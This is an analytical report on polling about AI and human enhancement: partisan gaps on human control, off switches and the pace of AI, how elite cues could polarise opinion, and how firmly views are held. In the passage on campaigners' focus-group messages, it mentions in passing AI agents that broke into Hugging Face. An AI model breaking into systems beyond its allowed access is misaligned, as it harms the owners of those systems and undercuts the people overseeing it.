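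Even in this sample, uploading averaged 3.7, below the neutral point of 4, while using technology to evolve humankind averaged 4.9. The students' low scores may partly reflect where they live, which the researchers describe as particularly conservative. The researchers did not ask the students which fandoms they belonged to. The survey also cannot show whether science fiction leads people to favor transhumanism or attracts people who already do.

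In 2013, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the transhumanist think tank where Hughes works, ran a smaller survey that asked its readers about their politics. It got more than 400 responses. About half the respondents called themselves "technoprogressives", and the institute published the political labels this group chose. They could choose as many as they liked: 69% chose a liberal or social democratic label, 14% chose one from the libertarian right and 2% called themselves conservative.

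These figures do not show that transhumanists in general are on the left. The term "technoprogressive" began as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism, so people on the right had a reason to avoid it. Across the whole sample, the published figures confirm only that about a third of respondents chose a liberal or social democratic label. The readers were also unusual. Of the technoprogressives, 91% were male, half had a postgraduate or professional degree and 60% were atheists or agnostics.

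They were much keener on merger than the public. Among technoprogressives, 73% said they would have their minds copied to computers if that were the only way to continue as a conscious person, compared with 43% of the other respondents. Both surveys had self-selected samples, so neither shows which party supporters of merger prefer.

### Whether left and right object for different reasons

People on the right might reject merger because it violates something sacred, and people on the left because it would favour the rich or give companies more power. If so, majorities in both parties could oppose brain chips while agreeing on little else about them.

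There is better evidence about the right's reasons. Koverola and colleagues found in experiments that people who condemned brain implants tended to be more prone to sexual disgust and to care more about the "binding" moral values of loyalty, authority and purity. They describe both traits as typical of a conservative worldview. Together with the findings on religion and mind uploading, this makes it likely that many conservatives reject merger out of concern for sanctity, though people who hold such values don't necessarily vote Republican.

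Worries on the left are easy to document, but it is harder to show that they are why people on the left reject merger. Brooks and colleagues cite earlier research in which people suspected that corrupt governments and corporations would misuse transhumanist technology and increase inequality. In the 2021 Pew survey, 59% said they would find exoskeletons more acceptable if employers could use them only to improve safety and not to raise productivity.

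Several results count against this idea. The Spanish adults in the experiment on access leaned left of centre, yet wider access did not make them significantly more favourable to enhancement. In the studies of mind uploading, people who cared more about fairness did not reliably condemn it more. People who cared more about preventing harm condemned it more in both samples of Finnish library visitors, but not among the Americans or the Finnish students. Laakasuo and colleagues think this link was probably due to chance. However, the story participants read did not mention cost or companies, so it gave them little reason to think about inequality.

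Distrust of companies does not clearly divide the parties either. Rainie and colleagues asked how much say different groups should have in setting standards for exoskeletons. Democrats and Republicans differed modestly or not at all on workers, employers and manufacturers, but 46% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans would give federal agencies a major role.

Appeals to the sacred should matter least to the least religious Americans, yet in 2021 half of them called brain chips meddling with nature, and 44% thought widespread use would be bad for society. The 44% could all have been among those who saw chips as meddling, so these figures do not establish a separate secular objection. But 49% saw chips as ordinary self-improvement, and only 20% thought they would be good for society. At least 29% therefore had no objection in principle but still did not say chips would be good for society. Concerns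 about safety, inequality or corporate power could explain this, though many may simply have been unsure.

A survey could test this by asking people in each party who refuse a chip what their main reason is, and then whether they would accept one if that reason no longer applied. If Democrats refuse mainly because of inequality, more of them should accept a chip that is free to everyone, while people who think a chip violates God's plan should still refuse.

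## How far Democrats and Republicans differ

Reports on AI polls often confuse majority agreement in both parties with a lack of difference between the parties, but either can occur without the other. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans expected AI to widen the income gap, more than four in ten of each but not a majority of either. Among young voters in the Heartland poll, large minorities of both parties were likewise willing to give AI control of most public policy.

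In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred the institute's overall vision for AI, a gap of 16 points.

### Measuring the party gap

The party gap is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, so it is negative when more Republicans gave the answer. At the 95% level, its margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(d × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂])

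where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two parties, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and d is the design effect.

The Future of Life Institute's poll had 1,004 respondents, but its margin of error is the same as that of a random sample of about 435, a design effect of about 2.3. Of the respondents, 95% had voted in 2024, 48% of them for Harris and 50% for Trump, or about 460 and 480 people. The actual numbers may be a little different because these percentages are weighted.

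If we treat this opt-in panel as a random sample, these figures give the 16-point gap a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The two groups therefore do differ, and the true gap is probably between 8.5 and 23.5 points. We can be just as confident that majorities of both groups agree, because the 73% among Trump's voters is far above half and has a margin of only about 6 points.

In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,559 adult citizens in late July, the party gap on whether AI is advancing too quickly was 12 points, which is small by the standards of American politics. In the same survey, 65% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats favoured raising military spending by about $250 billion, a gap of 54 points. The gap on whether the country was spending too much on the war in Iran was 57 points.

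### Which subjects divide the parties

The party gap on AI varies widely by subject. The table below combines results from AP-NORC's September poll with four other sources from 2026: the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*, a YouGov survey on technology, and Morning Consult's *Flash Survey*, conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

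| View | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the environment | Annenberg | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | 5 |
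| Nobody should build AI smarter than humans until they can control it | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | Morning Consult | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Restrict exports of AI to adversaries | AI Policy Institute | 61% | 72% | −11 |

The parties are closest on human control. They also gave it similar priority in the September AP-NORC poll, and Labow reports the same for protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties could still differ slightly. AP-NORC's April poll of 2,596 adults (2026) had margins of error of 3.8 points for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans. If we adjust these for the smaller September sample, a gap on human control would have a margin of about 5 points.

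The 22-point gap between the parties on the pace of AI has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. The Associated Press's account in Fortune describes "bipartisan concern" about the speed of development, which is fair if it means that many people in both parties are concerned. But the share of Republicans who think AI is developing too fast is 54%, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so it is slightly uncertain whether they are a majority, though there is no such doubt that most Republicans support human control.

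Republicans may be less worried about the pace of AI because they expect more from it. In a YouGov poll at the start of June, 46% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and 28% a negative one, while Democrats were more likely to expect a negative effect. People who expect to gain from AI have a reason to want it soon, but they may want an off switch as much as anyone else.

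On AI's environmental effects, the parties differ mostly in how worried they are. Only 17% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey expected AI to be good for the environment. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect good and bad effects to balance out. When the center asked about medical research in the spring, 57% of each party expected AI to have a positive impact.

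The question about the end of the human race referred to "a technology" and did not name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Fewer than half of either party were concerned. The much larger majorities for human control must therefore include many people who do not fear extinction. If 83% of Republicans want an off switch and 37% are concerned that technology will end humanity, at least 46% want the switch without having that concern. (The two figures come from different samples, so this is only approximate.)

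In the same YouGov survey, the parties were much further apart on some familiar political subjects. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about technology's effect on the environment (75% to 39%) and on economic inequality (70% to 44%). Republicans were more concerned about moral values (75% to 63%).

One explanation is that people apply their existing political views to questions about AI, but have no party position on an off switch. This fits the gaps on the environment and foreign competition. It fits regulation less well, since some proposals for regulating AI hardly divide the parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of each party supported a bill requiring safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems, and 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

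CHRR, a research centre at Ohio State University, surveyed Ohio residents and found that liberals and conservatives had similar attitudes. Both groups wanted to use AI productively without losing control of it. Many of the participants had been to college, so the result may not hold for the whole state.

### How wording changes the gap

Several partisan gaps in the AI Policy Institute's June poll are wider than the institute reported. Under the heading "Partisan differences are negligible", its report gives the widest gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls. But in the institute's own crosstabs, which break down every answer by party, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's over no regulation, a gap of 17 points.

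The poll surveyed 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, and its stated margin of error implies a design effect of about 1.85. The gaps between the parties therefore have margins of error of about 7 points on the most popular measures and 9 or 10 points on most others. The 5-point gap on the off switch could easily be due to chance and can fairly be called "negligible", but the 17-point gap on the ban is too large for that description.

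The parties disagreed on data centres. Democrats split evenly, at 44% each, between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with AI guardrails. Republicans preferred allowing them with guardrails, by 54% to 29%.

The institute also asked about safety review in several ways, and the party gap changed direction depending on the wording.

| What the question proposed | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap |
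|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of AI models, already under way with major companies | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| A formal review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| A bill in Congress requiring companies to test their systems | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Required government review, rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| A review similar to the one for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 |

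Democratic support varied by 20 points across these questions and Republican support by 10. Democrats were least supportive when the question described what the federal government was already doing under Trump, and somewhat more supportive when a question mentioned a plan from White House officials. They may have been reacting to the administration more than to safety review itself. In a May poll, CBS News found that most Democrats doubted government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately, while Republicans were divided.

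However, respondents to the first three questions were given arguments for and against a single proposal before giving their view of it, while respondents to the last two chose between two approaches. The proposals also differed, since the bill would have companies do the testing. The 12-point gap on drug-style review is therefore good evidence of how far the parties differ on that question, but not of how far they differ on government review in general.

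The gap also depends on whether we compare parties or voters. Democrats were 11 points less likely than Republicans to support export controls, but Harris voters were only 2 points less likely than Trump voters. On government testing, Democrats were 9 points less likely to be in favor, and Harris voters 1 point less likely. Drug-style review had more support among Democrats, and there the gap grew from 12 points between parties to 16 between voters. The institute counts people who lean towards a party as independents, and comparing voters includes many of them. Republicans' greater support for security measures is therefore less certain than the table of parties suggests.

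Part of the difference between the parties arises because a larger share of Democrats are women. In this poll, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, as were 65% of women and 47% of men. Women made up 64% of the Democrats and 47% of the Republicans. If the gap between women and men is 18 points in both parties, the larger share of women would raise the Democratic figure by about 3 points (0.17 × 18), a third of the 9-point party gap.

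### Did the parties move apart on the pace of AI in 2026?

Three polls from the summer and autumn of 2026 seem to show Democrats and Republicans moving apart on whether AI is advancing or developing too fast. The margins in the last column are estimates, and those for the first poll are based on the assumption that YouGov interviewed about as many people as it did in July.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Approximate margin |
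|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 | 8 |
| YouGov, 25 to 27 July | 68% | 56% | 12 | 8 |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 | 6 |

National opinion hardly changed. The share of all respondents who said "too fast" or "too quickly" was 65%, then 63%, then 64%. It had been 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). If the parties did move apart, their shifts must have roughly cancelled out.

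The two YouGov polls are the easiest to compare because the same company ran both. The gap between the parties grew by 7 points, but the margin of error for that change is about 11 points, so it could well be chance. The fall among Republicans, from 66% to 56%, is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 points. This suggests a real change, but two polls are too few to establish a trend.

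The larger jump is between polls by different pollsters. In both YouGov polls, about 11% or 12% chose none of the three answers on pace, and in Pew's February survey 16% chose "not sure". AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents, so it apparently did not offer "not sure". Unsure respondents would have had to choose one of the three, and may have chosen the one their party favours.

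Leaving out the unsure option could widen the gap between the parties considerably. Suppose 11% of each party in YouGov's July poll were unsure, and that without this option all the Democrats among them would have said "too quickly" and all the Republicans "about right". Then 79% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans would have said "too quickly", a gap of 23 points, without anyone changing their mind. Unsure people are unlikely to divide so neatly, but even a weaker tendency of this kind would explain part of the jump.

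The pollsters also recruit respondents differently: YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a probability panel. Small changes in wording may also affect the results. When YouGov asked a similar question in early May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, compared with 65% three weeks later.

AP-NORC found the largest gap between the parties, and the treatment of independents who lean toward a party cannot explain why. AP-NORC counts these leaners with the parties, which should have made its gap smaller. YouGov's weighting targets, by contrast, are 31% Democrats and 33% Republicans, which leaves more than a third of the public outside both parties.

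These polls are better evidence that Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI. All three found this, as did a poll of registered voters reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The polls agree less about age. In the Fox News poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use was moving too fast, but AP-NORC found more concern among young people.

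### The same people in spring and summer

The Annenberg Public Policy Center provides a better test of whether the parties moved apart, because it asked largely the same people the same questions twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The panel is a probability sample, and the center counts people who lean toward a party with that party.

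The survey did not ask about the pace of AI development. Its closest question was whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The answers are only an indirect guide to views on pace, because someone might think AI is developing at the right speed and still want more regulation.

| View | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer | Gap, spring | Gap, summer |
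|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% | 24 | 22 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% | 7 | 5 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% | 18 | 15 |

None of the three gaps grew in the survey. The small decreases could be due to chance, as could the overall rise in the share who wanted more regulation, from 65% to 68%. The gap on regulation may still have widened by a few points, because the estimated change has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

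Opposition to data centres rose by about 12 points overall in four months, far more than chance would explain. It rose in both parties, and they did not move further apart, which shows that opinion on a subject related to AI can change quickly without becoming more partisan.

Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, six days before YouGov's July poll began and more than two months before AP-NORC's. The Annenberg results are evidence against a growing divide in the first half of the year, but the parties' views could have diverged after that. The simplest test would be for AP-NORC to repeat its question about pace.

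### Left and right in Europe

A Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues found no detectable difference between left and right in how much human control people wanted, but its margin of error allowed for a difference of nearly 0.2 in either direction on a four-step scale. A difference that size would result if about one in five people on the far left chose an answer one step stricter, or one step less strict, than their counterparts on the far right.

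This difference would not be trivial, but it is between people at the two ends of the political spectrum. Most voters are nearer the middle, so a typical voter on the left and a typical voter on the right would differ less.

The Swiss result is consistent with the small party gaps on human control in the United States. It provides little evidence about whether the Swiss left and right would also divide over the pace of AI or its effect on the environment, where American party gaps are much larger. Switzerland also cannot represent all of Europe. Its main parties govern together, which may give their supporters less reason to take opposite sides on a new issue than voters have in Britain, where one party usually governs and another opposes it.

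## Politicians, churches and campaigners, and whether agreement will last

Whether Democrats and Republicans keep agreeing about human control of AI depends partly on what their leaders say. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what supporters should think on an issue. Enough of these cues can divide the parties on an issue where they used to agree.

### How a shared opinion becomes a party one

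Suppose 80% of each party wants a law requiring an off switch for powerful AI. A president then attacks the law as a gift to China, and the opposition's leaders defend it. Some of the president's supporters have never thought much about off switches and trust his judgement, so they stop supporting the law. If a quarter of those in his party who wanted the law change their minds, support there falls to 60%. The parties are now 20 points apart, though no one has learned anything new about AI. Political scientists call this sorting, because people's opinions come to match their party.

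Supporters can only follow leaders whose positions they know. On every issue that Levendusky, a political scientist, examined, people who knew the parties' leaders were far apart were much more likely to hold their own party's view. People who follow politics closely may have more consistent opinions anyway, which could account for part of the link.

Experiments avoid that problem. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* reports two, on drilling and immigration. When the parties were polarised, party endorsements influenced people's opinions more and information about the policy influenced them less, yet people felt more confident in their opinions.

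Cues don't always work so well. Tappin and Mckay (2026) note in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the influence of cues varies dramatically between contexts. Zaller, who wrote a well-known book on how leaders shape opinion, later pointed to strong evidence that presidents can get their supporters to follow them on major issues. But the same research found that supporters gave the opinions they adopted this way little weight when they voted.

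Vaccines are a possible precedent. Party differences over them grew substantially in the 2010s, though *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes the cause as contested. Possible explanations include cues from political elites and differences in how partisans process information.

### Politicians take sides

In Congress, views on AI now largely follow party lines. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view. Yet in 2024, the twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats on a House task force on AI jointly backed its 85 recommendations.

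Mathur calls her method subjective, and she moved about a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" group after their offices protested. Democrats seem less sure of their side than Republicans are of theirs, perhaps because AI companies are spending heavily on elections. Her categories also measure enthusiasm for AI and regulation rather than support for human control.

President Trump has given some of the clearest cues. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Schneier argues in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that this order clarified where each political camp stood. But Trump later issued another order that added some oversight of AI companies, and state Republicans don't always follow him. According to Fortune (2026), Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill requiring independent audits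 of companies that develop advanced AI, despite a threat from Trump.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff offer an explanation for why only some AI bills divide legislators. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those they invited, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can set off a party fight: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who joins the debate, and which existing area of policy they attach AI to.

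In the early years, sponsors of AI bills could often choose an area the parties were not already fighting over. This became harder as politicians tied AI to subjects that one party already claimed as its own. An off-switch requirement doesn't clearly belong to any of those subjects, but a new federal agency to enforce it would raise the parties' existing disagreement about the size of government.

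### The case against slowing down

Republicans who oppose strict limits on AI often point to China. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the argument in the White House's AI Action Plan that regulation would stop the United States from becoming the dominant force in AI. In August 2026 a White House official accused Democrats of wanting to "weaken America's competitive edge over China", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

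This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone. If American companies pause and Chinese companies don't, someone still builds the most powerful AI, and Americans have less say over how it works. The objection is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, or against an off switch, which need not slow a company much.

Technology investors also argue that delaying AI would harm people. If AI would bring new medicines, for example, some people would die waiting for them. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI, has called developing AI a moral obligation to our children and our future. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, wants to remove red tape so that the United States has the most AI infrastructure. Someone could accept both arguments and still want humans to be able to overrule AI.

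The China argument appeals to many voters, especially Republicans. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found in March 2025 that 65% of voters, including 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, considered keeping America's lead over China a worthwhile goal. In the same survey, 62% wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if they slowed innovation, so at least 27% must have held both views.

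In a Politico poll in September 2026, people had to weigh these aims against each other. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Earlier polls that mentioned only slower development found large majorities for caution, so many people seem to take the prospect of falling behind seriously. If the parties move further apart on AI, they are likely to do so over the pace of development.

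### What voters know about their leaders

Many Republicans do not know Trump's position on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken in mid-September, asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first in AI. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Asked for their own priority, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety.

At least 15% of Republicans therefore wanted safety first while believing that Trump did not. Others may have assumed that he agreed with them. While 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. If he made his position clearer, some of the undecided might adopt it, or they might realize that they disagree with him.

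Voters haven't settled on a party to trust with AI either. Republicans had a small advantage in a September New York Times/Siena poll reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Navigator Research's early October survey, reported in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), found a small Democratic advantage, but many people trusted neither party or were unsure. In Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers*, at least half of each party did not know which party's approach they preferred.

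Opinions of AI companies have already split by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll, Republicans and Democrats viewed these companies about equally well in 2024. By 2026 Republicans had grown more favourable, while Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Trump had allied himself with the industry in the meantime, which is consistent with voters taking cues from politicians, though Democrats may also have reacted to what the companies did.

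### The coalition for human control

The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a coalition that both parties' voters might trust. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists, among those who signed the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Ralph Nader, who ran for president from the left. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed.

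These people and groups agree about human control, but their signatures are weaker evidence of their views on merging with machines. The warning about an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity comes in a preamble that the Future of Life Institute signed alone. The other signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow. Those principles cover off switches, monopolies, child protection, legal liability and denying AI legal personhood. None of them mentions brain implants, human enhancement or mind uploading, so a signatory could want an implant without violating them.

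The coalition could slow partisan sorting if conservatives hear about human control from Bannon and Beck while people on the left hear about it from Nader and the unions. The institute also launched an $8 million advertising campaign in five states. But none of these people leads a party. Republican voters may also hear the opposite message from the White House, where critics of the institute call its work "doomerism" that would help China. The poll published with the declaration found support among both Trump's and Harris's voters, but it didn't test whether the signatories' names persuaded anyone.

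Some politicians have gone further than the declaration. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has attacked transhumanism in speeches, so he has publicly opposed merger as well as uncontrolled AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and sponsored another to halt new data centres. But he does not consider AI inherently bad. According to NOTUS, he wrote that the question is "WHO controls it & for what purpose?", which he and Bannon would probably answer differently.

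Pope Leo XIV, who devoted his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to AI, could reach Catholics in both parties. But religious leaders have few followers left to win over on merging with machines, since most highly religious Americans already object to brain chips. They could probably change more minds on AI itself, where opinions seem to differ less by religion.

### Testing the Pope's words against an investor's

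The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements by several of these figures (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). The survey combined a national sample with larger samples from Michigan and five states that reliably vote Republican: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. Respondents saw the statements in random order without the speakers' names. The table paraphrases each statement and shows how many voters nationally agreed.

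| Speaker | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment and develop systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains by speeding up science and raising productivity | 38% |
| David Sacks | The United States must cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% |
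| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Opinion on Andreessen's statement was evenly split, with 31% disagreeing. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's and 21% with Sacks's, so more people agreed than disagreed with the case for faster progress when the speaker argued for it in practical terms.

The Pope's statement is easier to agree with than the others. He asks developers to behave morally, which even an impatient investor could support, and he doesn't say what they should give up. Hawley's statement is a better test of agreement because people could reject its claim, but that claim is about class and power. None of the five statements mentions merging with machines or addresses whether people should be able to overrule AI.

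Hiding the names also means that the survey tested the arguments, not the effect of knowing who made them. Democrats might like Hawley's attack on a rich elite less if they knew it was his. The survey could have measured this by showing the name to a random half of the sample.

Before it ran the survey, the institute had campaigned against federal preemption, which would block states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI. But Toscano and Stone sometimes conclude more than their results support, as a second experiment in the same survey shows.

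### Adding a party label

In that experiment, respondents considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Toscano and Stone assigned the party and the position at random, then asked respondents whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

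Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-aligned voters in the most Republican states opposed Republican candidates who supported preemption, but those in Democratic states favoured them. The second result contradicts the authors' claim that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" win votes. The two groups may have differed because preemption would mostly override Republican legislators in the first group's states and Democratic legislators in the second's. If so, these voters were considering which party would lose power, as well as AI itself.

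The title of the institute's article on the survey, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, is also too broad. The evidence for it comes mainly from the results on preemption. Toscano and Stone found that any penalty for candidates in Republican states who backed faster permits for power plants was extremely modest.

This experiment shows how a candidate's position affects support for the candidate. To see whether cues change opinions, we need to know how a politician's name affects support for the policy. Demand Progress (2025), a group that campaigns against preemption, came close to testing this. It first asked about a bill to stop states from passing their own AI laws, without naming a party, and Democrats opposed the bill by 57% to 30%. It then told them that Trump and some Republicans were the main people proposing it and asked what Democratic leaders should do. 70%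 wanted their leaders to oppose the bill and 15% wanted them to support it.

Trump's name may have caused some of that 13-point rise in opposition. But the same people answered both questions, and the second asked about their leaders' duty instead of their own view. Without random assignment, we can't separate these effects.

Republicans had not followed Trump in supporting preemption either. In the same survey they opposed the bill by 47% to 41%. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* asked about adding preemption to the annual defence bill and found 43% of Trump's voters against it and 25% in favour, with the rest unsure. Harris's voters opposed it by a wider margin, 70% to 14%.

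Political arguments can have a very different effect without a party label. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned respondents to read either an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs by a fictitious politician, or nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

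The statements also brought people closer together. The pessimistic one had more effect on people who started out hopeful about the technology, and the optimistic one had more effect on people who started out worried. Sorting would have pushed them further apart. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, which Battiston and colleagues think may explain why politicians had said so little about AI. But respondents could not dismiss a statement because it came from the other party, as they could with a real speech by Trump or Sanders.

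Campaigners have found a similar openness in small groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. A case for safety rules worked with all of them when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how many voters would respond this way, or whether they still would after a party leader attacked the message.

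### Is technology a second political axis?

Some writers think technology divides people in ways that don't match left and right. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel contrasted "dynamists", who welcome open-ended change, with "stasists", who want to prevent change or have experts direct it. Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that attitudes to enhancement form a new dimension of politics alongside economics and culture, with transhumanists at one end and people who want to protect human nature at the other. The sociologist Steve Fuller expects left and right to give way to "up-wingers", who would take risks to go beyond human limits, and "down-wingers", who would stay within them.

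The theory would explain why Bannon and Nader signed the same declaration. It also fits some splits within the parties, such as the one between Trump's administration and the activists with Tea Party ties who, Axios reports, are protesting against data centres. Hughes found both views of the future on the left in his 2013 survey. Among radical leftists, 58% supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else, but none of the leftists who rejected transhumanism did. But he surveyed his institute's own readers, so we can't infer from the results how the public divides.

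If such an axis existed in the wider public, people's answers about different technologies would correlate with each other but have little to do with party. The AIMS surveys give mixed evidence that the answers correlate. People who supported banning enhanced humans and hybrids tended to be more afraid of AI, but they were not clearly more likely to think AI should be subservient to humans.

Small party gaps on human control are weak evidence for the second point, because an axis needs many people at both ends. Only about one voter in ten prefers more independent AI, even when a poll question includes an argument for it. The public is more evenly divided on the pace of AI, and the parties differ on it.

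The most direct evidence against the theory comes from a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, described in Dolan (2026), *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. The researchers asked how AI would affect jobs, prices and product quality, then grouped people statistically by their pattern of answers. The four groups ranged from people who expected broad benefits to people who saw a serious threat. Those who felt threatened favoured limits on AI to protect jobs, while the optimists preferred helping workers adapt.

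These beliefs closely matched people's existing political preferences, which suggests that AI will become part of ordinary party politics. But the questions were about the economy, and the parties already have positions on companies and workers. Questions about implants or mind uploading might have produced different groups, especially since religion strongly divides Americans on brain chips.

Democrats and Republicans agree on many other policies, so we don't need a new axis to explain why they agree on AI. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies across fourteen topics, including immigration and abortion. The parties have fought over both for decades while their voters agreed on some of the details, and the same could happen with AI.

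## How firmly people hold these views

An 80% majority can include many people who would drop the view if it meant giving something up, or who would answer differently if the pollster changed a few words. Pollsters can check for this by making people rank the dangers of AI, asking whether they would still favor caution if it had specific drawbacks, and varying the wording.

### Loss of control among other worries

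In AP-NORC's September poll, people rated each goal separately, so they could call human control and protecting workers equally important. When people have to choose, they tend to worry more about the economy than about loss of control. In a survey by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, 42% picked jobs as a leading concern about AI, 32% picked loss of human control and 12% picked extinction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters also leaned towards the economy when asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control.

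Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt people's privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation, while 43% said it made no difference to their own lives.

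In a July survey for Third Way, a centre-left think tank, voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families (Whittaker, 2026, *Proceed with Caution*). Many people can imagine losing a job or having their data stolen more easily than a machine that nobody can switch off.

People who rank safety as a top concern aren't necessarily worried about human control of AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 44% put safety and security among their top two concerns, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. That category covered cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so someone worried only about scams could have chosen it.

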